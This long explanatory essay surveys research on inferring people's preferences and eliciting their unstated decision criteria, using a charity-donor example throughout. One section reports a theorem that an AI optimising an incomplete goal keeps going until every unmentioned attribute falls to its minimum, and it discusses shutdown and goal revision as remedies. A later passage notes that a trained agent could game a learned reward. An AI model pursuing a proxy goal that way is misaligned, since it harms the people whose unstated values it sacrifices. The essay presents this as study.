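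The proof depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language, a term with no agreed definition. They tried counting a program's running time as well as its length, but this did not rule out the absurd pairs.

In practice nobody would believe the donor hates everything they do. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and conclude that people who judge one another's wants must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake. An AI can use such assumptions too, but someone has to supply them.

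### Predicting the donor perfectly

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion using a more practical problem, which he calls the "easy goal inference problem". The AI has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The table would include the donor's answer to every question the AI could ask. The AI only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, but Christiano still considers the problem wide open.

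An AI that used the table to imitate the donor would give to the food bank a sixth time. To choose better than the donor, it needs a model of their mistakes, so that it knows which parts of their behaviour not to copy. Developers usually train a model by rewarding accurate predictions, but that won't work here because "Profile 1, distracted by leaflets" and "cares only about overhead" predict the same gifts. Christiano doubts that writing a model of human error by hand would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. He also suspects that progress in cognitive science may show that the question had no definite answer.

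He accepts that a simple model of error is good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, which fits the success with Google Maps. The choice between three charities is less narrow than it looks, because whether it was a mistake to go by overhead depends on what the donor cares about more broadly. Five gifts provide little evidence of those broader concerns.

Because this donor asked for help with a choice they found hard to make alone, the AI has reason to try to improve on their choices, even if imitating them would be respectful.

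### Assumptions that make inference possible

The most common assumption is that people choose by a fixed rule, usually the Boltzmann rule. Rawat and Rust explain that even if the rule is correct, a person's behaviour over time fits many reward functions. If the food bank invites its regular supporters to a dinner every year, the donor may give because they enjoy giving or because they enjoy the dinner. An AI can move reward from the dinner to the gifts that lead to it without changing any of its predictions, as long as the dinners continue. If the food bank cancels them, the donor will keep giving only if they enjoy giving itself.

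Economists often deal with this by assuming they know the reward for one action in every situation, for example that keeping the money is worth zero. If that assumption is wrong, the model still fits past behaviour perfectly, but it gets the rewards wrong and may mispredict what the person will do when circumstances change. Another solution is to observe the same person in two settings where their actions have sufficiently different consequences. In the example, the AI would compare the donor's gifts before and after the last dinner.

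None of this helps if the AI assumes the wrong choice rule. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the method still produces a well-defined reward function, but that function may not be the person's. The AI may not notice the error, because its answer looks as definite as a correct one. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes inference from behaviour as highly brittle to such errors.

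*Supervised Reward Inference* proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the goal is already known, and using it to learn how behaviour and goals are related. Suppose the donor once had to choose a charity for a collection at work, and the task was to pick the one with the strongest evidence. Because the goal is known, the AI can check whether low overhead figures led the donor to pick a charity with weaker evidence. This seems to be one of the more promising remedies, though it assumes that people make the same mistakes with their own goals as with goals set by someone else.

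Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking instead at how a person reached a decision. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. If she worked out from the cards that she would probably win, she wants the money. If she judged from Bob's confidence that she would probably lose, and called anyway, she wants to please him. An AI can't read the donor's thoughts, but a browsing history might show whether they looked at a map or at the overhead figures before giving. The AI would still have to guess what each click meant.

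### Building biases into the model

A more direct approach is to describe particular biases and have the AI infer which ones apply. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for a kind of impatience called hyperbolic discounting. One of its examples is a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that treats departures from the person's preferences as random noise could predict the smoking well and still infer that the person values it.

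Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away might be worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 feels like $55. But they would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, because these feel like about $3.44 and $3.23. When day 30 arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

Only some people foresee that they will give in to temptation. In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in. Beth has similar tastes but knows she would give in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

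The program considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random noise. For each combination, it computes how likely such a person would be to take the observed route, and it updates the probabilities of all the combinations together. In one test, a person went to the doughnut shop on two trips out of three and took Beth's detour to the cafe on the other. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the cafe. A version that did not model impatience inferred that they preferred doughnuts, and had to treat the detour as noise.

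Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with those of human judges in three experiments.

- In the first, 120 people saw evidence that the traveller preferred the cafe, and then saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They rated temptation, or the avoidance of it, as the most plausible explanation.
- In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without any evidence about the traveller's tastes. Both they and the program favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. For example, Alice might not have known about a nearer doughnut shop.
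- In the third, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% concluded that the traveller preferred the cafe. With a reported margin of 7 points either way, this is consistent with an even split.

The experiments show that the program reasons roughly as people do about simple, familiar situations. They can't show that it finds out what anyone really wants, because the travellers were imaginary and the judges were also guessing. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than human judgement. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the program and the judges share some normative assumptions, such as that a detour around temptation is better evidence of what a person values than giving in to it.

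The donor's gifts could easily have a similar explanation. Perhaps they intend to give to the nets every January, but the food bank collects outside the supermarket in December and they give what they have there. This would fit Profile 1 together with Alice's kind of impatience.

Later researchers have added other human limitations. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues model people who plan a little, act and then plan again, so that an AI can infer a person's goal even from a poor plan. Each addition also gives the AI more ways to explain the same behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which is about AI agents, finds that an observer can only partly infer an agent's picture of the world from its behaviour. An AI could therefore be unable to tell whether the donor has odd values, false beliefs or poor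 self-control.

### Close calls reveal more than easy ones

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves that, for a simple kind of choice, decisions made under uncertainty reveal more about a person's preferences than clear-cut ones do. In its main example, an emergency room doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability of a heart attack given the test results. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat a heart attack incurs a loss of 1 − c. The best policy is to treat whenever q is at least c.

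A doctor who starts treating patients when the probability of a heart attack reaches 20% considers one missed heart attack as bad as four unnecessary treatments. But if the tests were always conclusive, every competent doctor would treat exactly the patients who needed it, however they weighed the two mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm could then learn how a doctor weighs them, even from an unlimited number of decisions.

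When there is uncertainty, an AI can estimate c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, if the number of decisions m satisfies

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

Here p measures how often the doctor sees cases close to the threshold. To estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the AI needs 74 decisions if the cases are spread evenly over all probabilities. It needs about 740 if cases near the threshold are a tenth as common. A donor who funds risky projects similarly weighs the risk of wasting money against the risk of missing a good opportunity, but few donors have made 74 such decisions.

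The donor's choices between charities also vary in how much they reveal about trade-offs. A gift to the food bank instead of the research fund has a probability of 75% under Profile 1 and 94% under Profile 2. It favours Profile 2 by only about 1.3 to 1 because the choice is fairly easy under both profiles. The profiles differ more on the choice between the nets and the food bank, where a single gift gives odds of 3.6 to 1.

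Laidlaw and Russell also consider people who ignore some of the available information, like a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the AI knows what the person ignores, the same formula applies. If it has to work this out, it needs extra technical assumptions, and the number of decisions it must observe can grow with the square of the required precision.

The model doesn't fit the donor who goes by the leaflet well, because it assumes that people make the best possible use of the information they consider. If overhead is unrelated to how much good a charity does per dollar, as the studies that Caviola and colleagues cite suggest, a donor who wanted to do good and used the leaflet well would ignore the overhead figures. A donor who follows those figures must either mind overhead for its own sake or have a false belief about it.

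### Which of the donor's records to use

These results suggest that the AI should look for records on which the competing explanations disagree, even if there are only one or two. Suppose the donor once gave to the nets instead of the research fund. A donor who goes by overhead would do this only 12% of the time, because the research fund has lower overhead. The probability is 91% under Profile 1 and 77% under Profile 2. On its own, the gift is slight evidence for Profile 1. But it also makes the leaflet explanation much less likely, so the five gifts to the food bank regain much of their weight as evidence for Profile 2. The odds for Profile 2 rise from 5 to 1 to about 25 to 1.

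The AI also needs to know what the donor saw and what else they could have chosen, and a bank statement shows neither. The AI may learn more from one gift with the original appeal attached than from years of statements, since the appeal shows which figures were on the page.

The AI should count decisions, not payments. The 600 to 1 figure assumed that the donor chose between the two charities five separate times. If the donor chose once and then let the gift renew automatically four times, the evidence is only 3.6 to 1, even before it considers the leaflet.

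Gifts the donor planned in advance deserve more weight than gifts made on the spot. A standing order to the nets, set up before the December collections begin, resembles Beth's detour and might outweigh several gifts outside the supermarket. Gifts made under pressure deserve less weight. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the product. An AI that takes every response to an emotional appeal at face value would make the same mistake. The AI should also consider whether the donor has complained about a gift or cancelled one.

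Recent choices are usually better evidence of what a person wants than old ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier models of human error assume that a person behaves the same way throughout. A donor who started giving ten years ago has probably learned something about charities since then, so the early gifts may reflect beliefs the donor no longer holds.

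Most donors will have few records that pass these tests. If the AI knows only that a donor gave to the food bank five times, and not what prompted the gifts, it can lean slightly towards Profile 2, but it should still treat Profile 1 as possible and ask the donor why they gave.

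## Finding criteria the person has not mentioned

Asking the donor why they gave will reveal some of their criteria, but probably not all. When people say what matters to them in an important decision, they typically leave out about half of the criteria they later call relevant, including some they rank highest.

### What people leave out

Bond, Carlson and Keeney tested this in *Generating Objectives* (2008), using decisions their participants knew well. In the first study, 62 MBA students imagined choosing a business school again and wrote down every relevant "objective", the paper's term for a criterion. They listed 7.4 on average. They then read a master list of 28 objectives, such as location and the availability of electives, and ticked each one that mattered to them. Finally, they matched the ticked objectives to the ones they had written down and ranked their top ten.

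The students ticked 13.6 objectives on average, and 7.6 of those matched nothing they had written. Of the 62 students, 71% had left out at least one of the five objectives they ranked as most important, and 10% had left out the one they ranked first.

The second study repeated this with 70 students in a weekend MBA programme for executives, but they gave their rankings a week later. The delay made them less likely to remember which objectives they had thought of themselves, and so less likely to favour those out of pride. The third study followed 28 students who were choosing a summer internship. They had a week to write their lists, with a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people.

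| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked on the master list | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Ticked and already written down | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Ticked but new | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Left out at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | not measured |
| Left out their most important objective | 10% | 35% | not measured |

Bond and colleagues interpret the jump from 10% to 35% as a sign that the first study understated the problem. People's rankings may instead have changed during the week, and some of the 35% may have written down what seemed most important to them at the time.

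Laziness doesn't seem to explain the omissions, because students who wrote shorter lists did not tend to find more new objectives on the master list. Participants also matched the two lists generously. One counted a wish for multicultural coworkers as a match for "opportunities to interact with senior managers". However, the counts depend on how finely the master list divides objectives. The internship list had separate entries for a prestigious internship, a respected company and a better résumé, which some students might regard as a single objective.

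Keeney found something similar outside the classroom in 1995, when he interviewed 12 executives about what a new software company, Seagate Software, should try to achieve. He prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and let them revise their lists afterwards. Together they produced 39 objectives, but the average executive named only 14, or 36%. This is weaker evidence than the student experiments, because the executives agreed as a group that the combined list described the company's aims, but each of them may not have personally cared about all 39.

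### Did the list suggest its own answers?

People may tick criteria on a list just because they sound sensible. For example, a student who reads "availability of electives" may decide on the spot that electives should matter.

Bond and colleagues tested for this in the internship study. About five days after ticking their objectives, the students rated each one from 1 to 9 for importance. The objectives they had written down themselves averaged 7.4, and those they had only recognised on the list averaged 6.8. The researchers also added a bogus objective, the chance to mentor other employees, which no student had mentioned and wasn't on the master list. It averaged 2.9.

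The bogus objective shows that students didn't rate everything highly, but it was easy to reject. "Helps me improve my communication skills" is a better comparison because it is a plausible aim. Only five students ticked it on the master list, and its average rating was 4.7, about two points lower than the objectives students recognised as their own.

This is reasonable evidence that people weren't just agreeing with the list. It doesn't show whether a student had cared about electives all along and forgotten, or began to care when they read the word. The first is an unarticulated criterion and the second is an unformed preference. They look the same on a tick sheet, though a criterion that the donor still endorses a week later is safer to use in either case. (The AI also influences the donor by choosing what goes on the list, a problem for a later section.)

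### What happens to the criteria nobody named

Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that people who overlook objectives make worse decisions. For the donor, the damage depends on which criterion is missing and how much it matters.

With equal weights on the two criteria the donor mentioned, the food bank scores 0.95 and the nets score 0.25, but the nets rank first under Profile 1. Each of the two middle rows below omits one criterion and keeps the other weights in the same proportion as in Profile 1.

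| Criteria the AI counts | Bed nets | Food bank | Research fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness and overhead, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Nearness, overhead and evidence, as in Profile 1 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Nearness, overhead and effect, as in Profile 1 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| All four, Profile 1 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| All four, equal weights | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

Remembering evidence alone does not change the result, while remembering effect alone puts the nets first. But the food bank still wins if the AI gives all four criteria the same weight, so the AI needs at least a rough idea of how much a new criterion matters before it changes its advice.

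Omissions are more dangerous when an AI can keep changing the world to suit an incomplete goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this mathematically. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and would like more of each, but the AI's goal includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so past a certain point the AI can increase one only by decreasing another.

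One example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each is represented by a number, and the true value of a state of the platform is the sum of the four. Because people's attention and screen space are limited, the model requires the squares of the four numbers to add up to no more than 100. The designers tell the system to increase only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

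Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below zero. (These figures are invented.)

| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score the AI sees | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the true value rises from 16 to 20, as the designers hoped. But the system keeps going because its own score is still rising, and the designers end up worse off than when they started.

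Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If some diversity remained, the system could get a higher score by giving up a little of it and using the freed attention for revenue, so the process would not have settled. This happens even if the score does not penalize diversity, because the system can always use the resources that diversity takes up.

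Reaching the minimum may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. A second theorem gives conditions under which it isn't:

1. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, when each further unit of an attribute is worth less and less, or takes up more and more of the resource, until the trade stops being worthwhile.
2. At least one unmentioned attribute can fall very far.

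Under these conditions, pursuing any fixed goal that leaves out even one attribute the person cares about will eventually push their well-being below any given level, as long as the second condition holds strongly enough. If the first condition fails, at least one incomplete goal does not guarantee this outcome.

The donor's choice is only an analogy, because an AI that picks one charity from a list of three can't push anything to its minimum. And if the nearest charities also did the most good, forgetting about effect would do no harm. The theorem would apply more directly to an AI that ran the food bank and was told to cut overhead. It might cut the staff who check whether the food reaches hungry people, if that work counted as overhead and nobody had mentioned it.

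### Repairing an incomplete goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to forbid the AI to change any attribute that its goal leaves out. Every gain in the AI's score is then a real gain for the person. But the AI has to protect many things that nobody has listed for it.

The second remedy is to let the person revise the goal, or switch the AI off, at regular intervals. This fails if the AI can be arbitrarily wasteful, because it might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. In that worst case, the person does best to switch it off immediately. If the AI never wastes resources, the person can do better by naming the attributes with the highest sensitivity:

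sensitivity = (gain in true value per unit of the attribute) / (resources used per unit of the attribute)

At the start of the platform example, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to name the first two. Midway, all four have a sensitivity of 0.1, and the designers should stop the system or change its goal. If they revise the goal often enough, and the system changes things slowly enough, every step is an improvement until the candidate attributes for the goal have equal sensitivity.

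Combining the two remedies works even better. At each step, the person names the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the AI holds all the others fixed. The process then converges on the best state available.

These proofs assume that the person knows what they value and can tell which attributes matter most at the moment. But between 10% and 35% of Bond and colleagues' participants failed to name even their most important objective. Someone using the platform has an advantage over those participants, because watching it get worse may remind them of what they forgot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences and the limits of human rationality to future work.

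### Getting people to name more

If the person has to help repair the goal, the AI needs ways to help them remember what they care about. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) looked for methods that work without a ready-made list of objectives. They first asked 94 students to list their objectives for buying a poster, then showed them a longer list and asked why they had missed so many. About half blamed thinking too narrowly, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough.

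Bond and colleagues also looked for narrow thinking in their earlier data. They sorted the master list into four groups of similar objectives and ranked the groups for each student by how many objectives the student had written down from each. In the first study, students named an average of 2.60 objectives from their fullest group and 0.58 from their emptiest, compared with the 1.84 and 1.36 the researchers expected if the groups made no difference.

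This comparison is misleading because the largest of a set of random numbers will be above their average. Suppose a student has 14 relevant objectives, spread as evenly as possible over four groups, and remembers six of them at random. On average, the group with the most remembered objectives will contain about 2.5 of the six, and the group with the fewest about 0.6. The students' lists were hardly more lopsided than that, so the main evidence for narrow thinking is what people said about themselves.

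Category names, which should help people who think too narrowly, had mixed results. Twenty doctoral students first listed their objectives for a dissertation topic without help, then added an average of 4.5 more after seeing headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". But they might have added these just because they had a second chance to think. In the next experiment, 158 MBA students wrote a single list, with or without headings. Those with headings listed more objectives (12.7 on average, against 9.2), but both groups later found an average of 7.9 objectives on the master list that they had missed. The headings seem to have made their answers more detailed but not more complete.

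Examples appeared to do harm. A third group in the same experiment was first shown four sample objectives and then missed 10.8. Memory researchers have found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. An AI that opens with "for instance, do you care about location or overhead?" may therefore make it harder for the donor to think of other criteria.

The most useful experiment compared six ways of asking people for a second attempt at listing their objectives. The 295 participants were MBA students who had already listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship. One group reviewed their lists. The other five first read a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their important objectives, that the missing ones matter just as much, and that most people can find more with a little thought.

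| Request | Objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The paper's abstract credits both the category names and the warning, but in this experiment most of the gain came from the warning. Adding category names to it brought no statistically reliable gain, while setting a higher target did bring more objectives. The extra objectives were rated about as important as those the students had listed first, averaging 7.23 out of 9 compared with 7.28.

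These students found objectives they considered important before they had seen a list, which is also the best answer to the objection that a list suggests its own answers. But the students were rating entries on a master list, so the comparison may have missed any objectives they added that matched nothing on it. The same three researchers ran all of these experiments, and nearly all participants were business students, so it's hard to say how well the exact figures would apply to donors.

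An AI could begin by telling the donor that most people leave out about half of what matters to them. Bond and colleagues suggest aiming for about twice the original number of criteria, which for this donor means two more. They also recommend asking why each criterion matters. If the donor says they want low overhead "so that the money does some good", they have named another criterion, effect per dollar.

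That answer would make overhead a means to something else. Bond and colleagues advise scoring options only on the things a person wants for their own sake, because scoring the means as well would count the same concern twice.

The AI should show a ready-made list only after these steps, so that the list doesn't crowd out the donor's own ideas. Bond and colleagues thought such a list would rarely exist for a personal decision, but a language model can now draft one in seconds. The finished list can be long without making the decision unmanageable. In Bond and colleagues' illustration, a person with 30 objectives might need only five to compare the final options.

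### Questions, examples and explanations

Once the AI suspects that a criterion is missing, it still has to raise it in a way that the donor can respond to. Saracay and colleagues, whose sweater study came up earlier, divide the features of a product into three types, using terms from economics:

- A search feature is one that the person can give a preference on as soon as someone asks, such as price.
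- An experience feature is one that they can judge only after seeing examples, such as a neckline.
- A credence feature is one that they need some technical knowledge to judge, such as the difference between two fabrics.

In one model, a person starts a conversation with preferences about only a few features. A question, an example or an explanation is enough to add a search feature to that set, but an experience feature needs an example and a credence feature needs an explanation. An AI that only asks questions will therefore never learn the person's preferences about experience or credence features.

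In the sweater study, the type of each feature for a participant depended on the help that person asked for. Of the 25 participants, 44% asked for both examples and explanations, and the other 56% asked for only one kind of help. Gender was the only feature that had the same type for everybody, so an AI can't rely on a fixed table of feature types. Requests for explanations did cluster on a few features, though, such as shoulder style.

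The study's success rates, 85% after examples and 75% after explanations, could be too high or too low. The study didn't ask any participants to answer again without help, so some might have succeeded just because they were asked a second time. But it also counted someone who read about shoulder styles and decided they didn't care as a failure, although that is a good result of an explanation. The participants were mostly young and were recruited by word of mouth.

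For simplicity, the model assumes that one suitable message is always enough for the person to form a preference, and that the preference never changes or fades once formed. Saracay and colleagues point out that real people may need to see examples before they realise that they need an explanation, and that they sometimes change their minds. The research on preference construction suggests that the second assumption is less realistic than the first, at least for trade-offs like distance against lives saved.

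The donor's four criteria might divide up as follows, although this is a guess about a typical donor.

| Criterion | Likely type | How the AI could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness | Search | Ask how much it matters that the charity is local |
| Low overhead | Search at first, but partly credence | Ask, then explain how little overhead reveals about the good a charity does |
| Effect per dollar | Experience | Show the nets and the food bank side by side |
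| Strength of evidence | Credence | Explain how a controlled trial differs from a charity's own success stories |

The donor mentioned the two criteria they could answer questions about and left out the two they would need help with. If that pattern is common, a person's opening request will be biased towards criteria that are easy to put into words. An epidemiologist would sort the table differently and might mention evidence first. Overhead is an awkward case because the donor has a ready answer, but an explanation could change it. An AI that moved on as soon as it got an answer would never find out whether it would change.

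Current systems may neglect explanations. The five models in Saracay and colleagues' shopping benchmark asked questions and showed examples, but never explained a technical feature without being asked.

### Surfacing differences without a list

These methods all rely on the person, the AI or whoever wrote the master list to think of the missing criterion. The AI can instead look at how the available options differ and ask the person which differences matter to them.

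*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing tool that suggests criteria the writer may not have mentioned. When the writer asks for something such as a draft email, a language model writes many versions. The tool records the model's internal activity for each version and finds the one to three directions in which that activity varies most. A second model names each direction, for example "warmth", and the writer sees it as a slider with sample text from both ends. Moving the slider changes the first model's internal activity directly, so the writer doesn't have to describe the change in words.

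Sixteen people used both the tool and an ordinary version in which they typed instructions. They found the sliders less demanding and less frustrating than typing, and felt about as successful with either version. They found the suggested dimensions useful, and 15 of the 16 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes. The study is small and relies on self-reports, but the result is much like what happened when Bond and colleagues' students saw a master list.

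Mallavarapu and Gu's tool finds the ways the model's drafts vary, which may not be the ways that matter to the writer. They call each slider a hypothesis, and writers can ignore a slider or add their own.

The same idea would show the donor nearness first, because the three charities' nearness scores range from 0 to 1. Evidence would come next with a range of 0.7, then effect with 0.6 and overhead with 0.4. The donor would see both of the missing criteria without anyone guessing that they were missing. But the order reflects only how much these charities differ, so effect would come third even though it is the most important criterion under Profile 1.

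Comparing options would not reveal a criterion on which they are all alike. Suppose the donor would object to any charity that takes government money, and all three of these do. The comparison would not reveal the objection, and the donor would want a fourth charity. People also overlook options. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of how well people think up alternatives for important decisions and which prompts help. The AI could add a few deliberately different charities to the comparison, including some that it doesn't expect the donor to choose.

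## Sharpening a vague criterion with examples

After the donor agrees to include strength of evidence, the AI still has to find out what they mean by it. They may mean results from randomised trials, which compare people chosen by lot to get help with people who weren't chosen. The research fund then scores 0.2, because hardly any of its projects have reached that stage. If they mean the judgement of experts in the field, the fund scores 0.8, because those experts think highly of it. If the other charities' scores stay the same, the second reading raises the fund's total under Profile 1 from 0.45 to 0.57, just above the food bank's 0.56.

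The nets still come first with 0.68, so the reading matters only if the donor wants a second choice or plans to split the money. Under Profile 2 the fund comes last on either reading, with 0.39 or 0.48. An AI should check whether the reading could change the donor's decision before asking the donor to define the criterion. A clear criterion may still be useful, since the donor could come back next year with a different list of charities.

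### Judging cases and proposing a rule

The AI can ask the donor to judge particular cases, then look for a rule behind the judgements. Most people find judging cases easier than defining a criterion, and a donor whose criterion is vague probably can't define it.

1. The donor judges a few cases that differ widely from one another.
2. The AI proposes a rule that would explain the judgements.
3. The AI looks for borderline cases, where the rule gives no clear answer or a slightly different rule would give another one, and asks the donor about them.
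4. If the donor's answer conflicts with the rule, the donor changes one or the other, and the cycle starts again.

The donor's first few rounds might go like this.

| Case | Donor's verdict | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent trials found that the programme works | Strong | The AI proposes "strong evidence means a randomised trial" |
| The charity's website has moving stories from people it helped | Weak | None |
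| The charity ran its own trial with 40 people | Weak | The AI adds "run by someone independent" |
| An independent trial found that the programme worked, but in another country | Unsure | The AI asks what would have to be similar |
| There is no trial, but independent experts expect the programme to work | Strong | The verdict conflicts with the rule |

The last case describes the research fund. The donor could widen the rule to include expert judgement, or take back the verdict if they realise the experts' titles impressed them. They could also let both kinds of evidence count, which would put the fund's score between 0.2 and 0.8. The fund needs 0.75 to tie with the food bank under Profile 1, so expert judgement would have to make up about 92% of the criterion.

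When a person's verdict conflicts with their stated reason, some evidence supports giving priority to the reason. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of estimating what each person valued. It used a survey in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies for a Dutch municipality, and many explained their choices in writing. The estimates were closer to those of human evaluators when the method prioritized people's reasons over conflicting choices. The evaluators were also guessing what other people valued, so this is only moderate support.

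### A system that guesses the rule

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a chat system that works through a similar cycle. The main test used a simple computer game in which four players each own a quarter of a grid of apples and garbage. The blue player earns points for picking apples and nothing for garbage. The user teaches the system what it means for the blue player to act "respectfully".

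1. The system sorts more than 1,000 recordings of the game into clusters of similar ones and shows the user the most typical recording from each cluster. The user says whether the blue player was respectful and explains why in one to three sentences.
2. A language model reads these explanations and guesses what the user is going by, such as whether the player stays in its own orchard. It also suggests alternatives, such as whether the player picks up garbage or takes other players' apples. The user says whether the guess is right and whether any of the alternatives matter. If this changes their view, they can judge the first recordings again.
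3. The system asks about the recordings it finds hardest to judge. For each new recording, a language model that has read the whole conversation gives one probability that the user would call it respectful and another that they would call it disrespectful. The uncertainty is 1 minus the gap between the two. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an uncertainty of 0.02, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.9. The user explains the most uncertain recording, the system adds the explanation to the conversation, and this repeats until no recording is above a set limit.
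4. The finished reward function consists of words. A language model reads the conversation and a text version of a recording, and answers 1 for respectful or 0 for not. Because it sees the whole recording, it can apply rules about order, such as collecting garbage before eating apples.

In a version for the donor, the AI could begin with a trial, a page of testimonials and an expert report. It might then guess that the donor cares about who ran the study, and save the charity's own 40-person trial for the third step.

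In the first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo talked to the system for an average of about 16 minutes and then judged 50 recordings. Blair and colleagues tested the reward functions on 20 of these recordings. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on respectful and disrespectful recordings, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. The full system averaged 68%. A version without the reflection stage averaged 59%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 5 to 13 percentage points.

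The participants meant different things by "respect". Blair and colleagues found 12 features in the participants' explanations. One person used a single feature, three people used seven each, and only one pair of participants relied on the same set. A small neural network trained on 30 of one person's judgements reached 59% accuracy, but one trained on everyone's judgements together reached 48%, no better than guessing.

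Some of the 9-point gain may come from people changing their minds. They judged the 50 recordings after the dialogue, and several said in interviews that the system's examples and suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The simpler version predicted these later judgements from what people had said before they reflected. This makes the result weaker evidence that the system uncovers what people already think, though it isn't necessarily a fault in a tool for sharpening vague criteria.

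The second study asked nine people what a driverless car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. The full system predicted 65% of their answers and the version without reflection 53%, a difference of two or three dilemmas out of 20 per person. Only one of the nine went back to revise earlier judgements. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people explain themselves even when their views stay the same. That is plausible, but the confidence interval for the improvement ran from 4 to 27 points. Ordinary neural networks did better here, predicting between 67% and 79% of answers, though they needed 30 answers from each person while the dialogue system used six examples. When people largely agree and answers are plentiful, a long conversation seems to add little.

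*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) is a follow-up that reports the same results from the same 30 people, so it is not a replication. It sets out the procedure as a formal algorithm and presents the dialogue as a way of constructing preferences instead of just collecting them. The two papers disagree on some details. The language model is GPT-4 Turbo in the first and GPT-3.5 in the second, both long out of date. According to the first, the version without reflection used only the explanations from step 1, but according to the second, it was also given the uncertain examples. If the first is right, the full system had more information as well as more reflection, and the study can't separate their effects.

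To save time, each participant went through the loops in steps 2 and 3 at most once, so the studies don't show whether people's definitions would have settled. The participants were also fairly similar to one another, as Blair and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody trained a player with the finished reward functions, and one trained to score well on them might learn behaviour that the language model would label respectful but the user would not.

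### Standards that change during grading

People's standards can change as they judge, even without a system that suggests alternatives. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models. The participants checked the work of a model that listed up to three well-known people or things in each tweet. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, asked the participants to mark answers as good or bad, and wrote automatic checks that matched their marks as closely as possible.

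Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after they saw a new kind of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them began by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items were proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call these changes criteria drift. People need criteria to grade answers, but they work out some of those criteria by grading.

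Grading also showed that participants could mean different things by the same phrase. All nine wanted no hashtags in the answers, but if a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen wrote the same check for both, which looked for the # character and so suited only the second participant.

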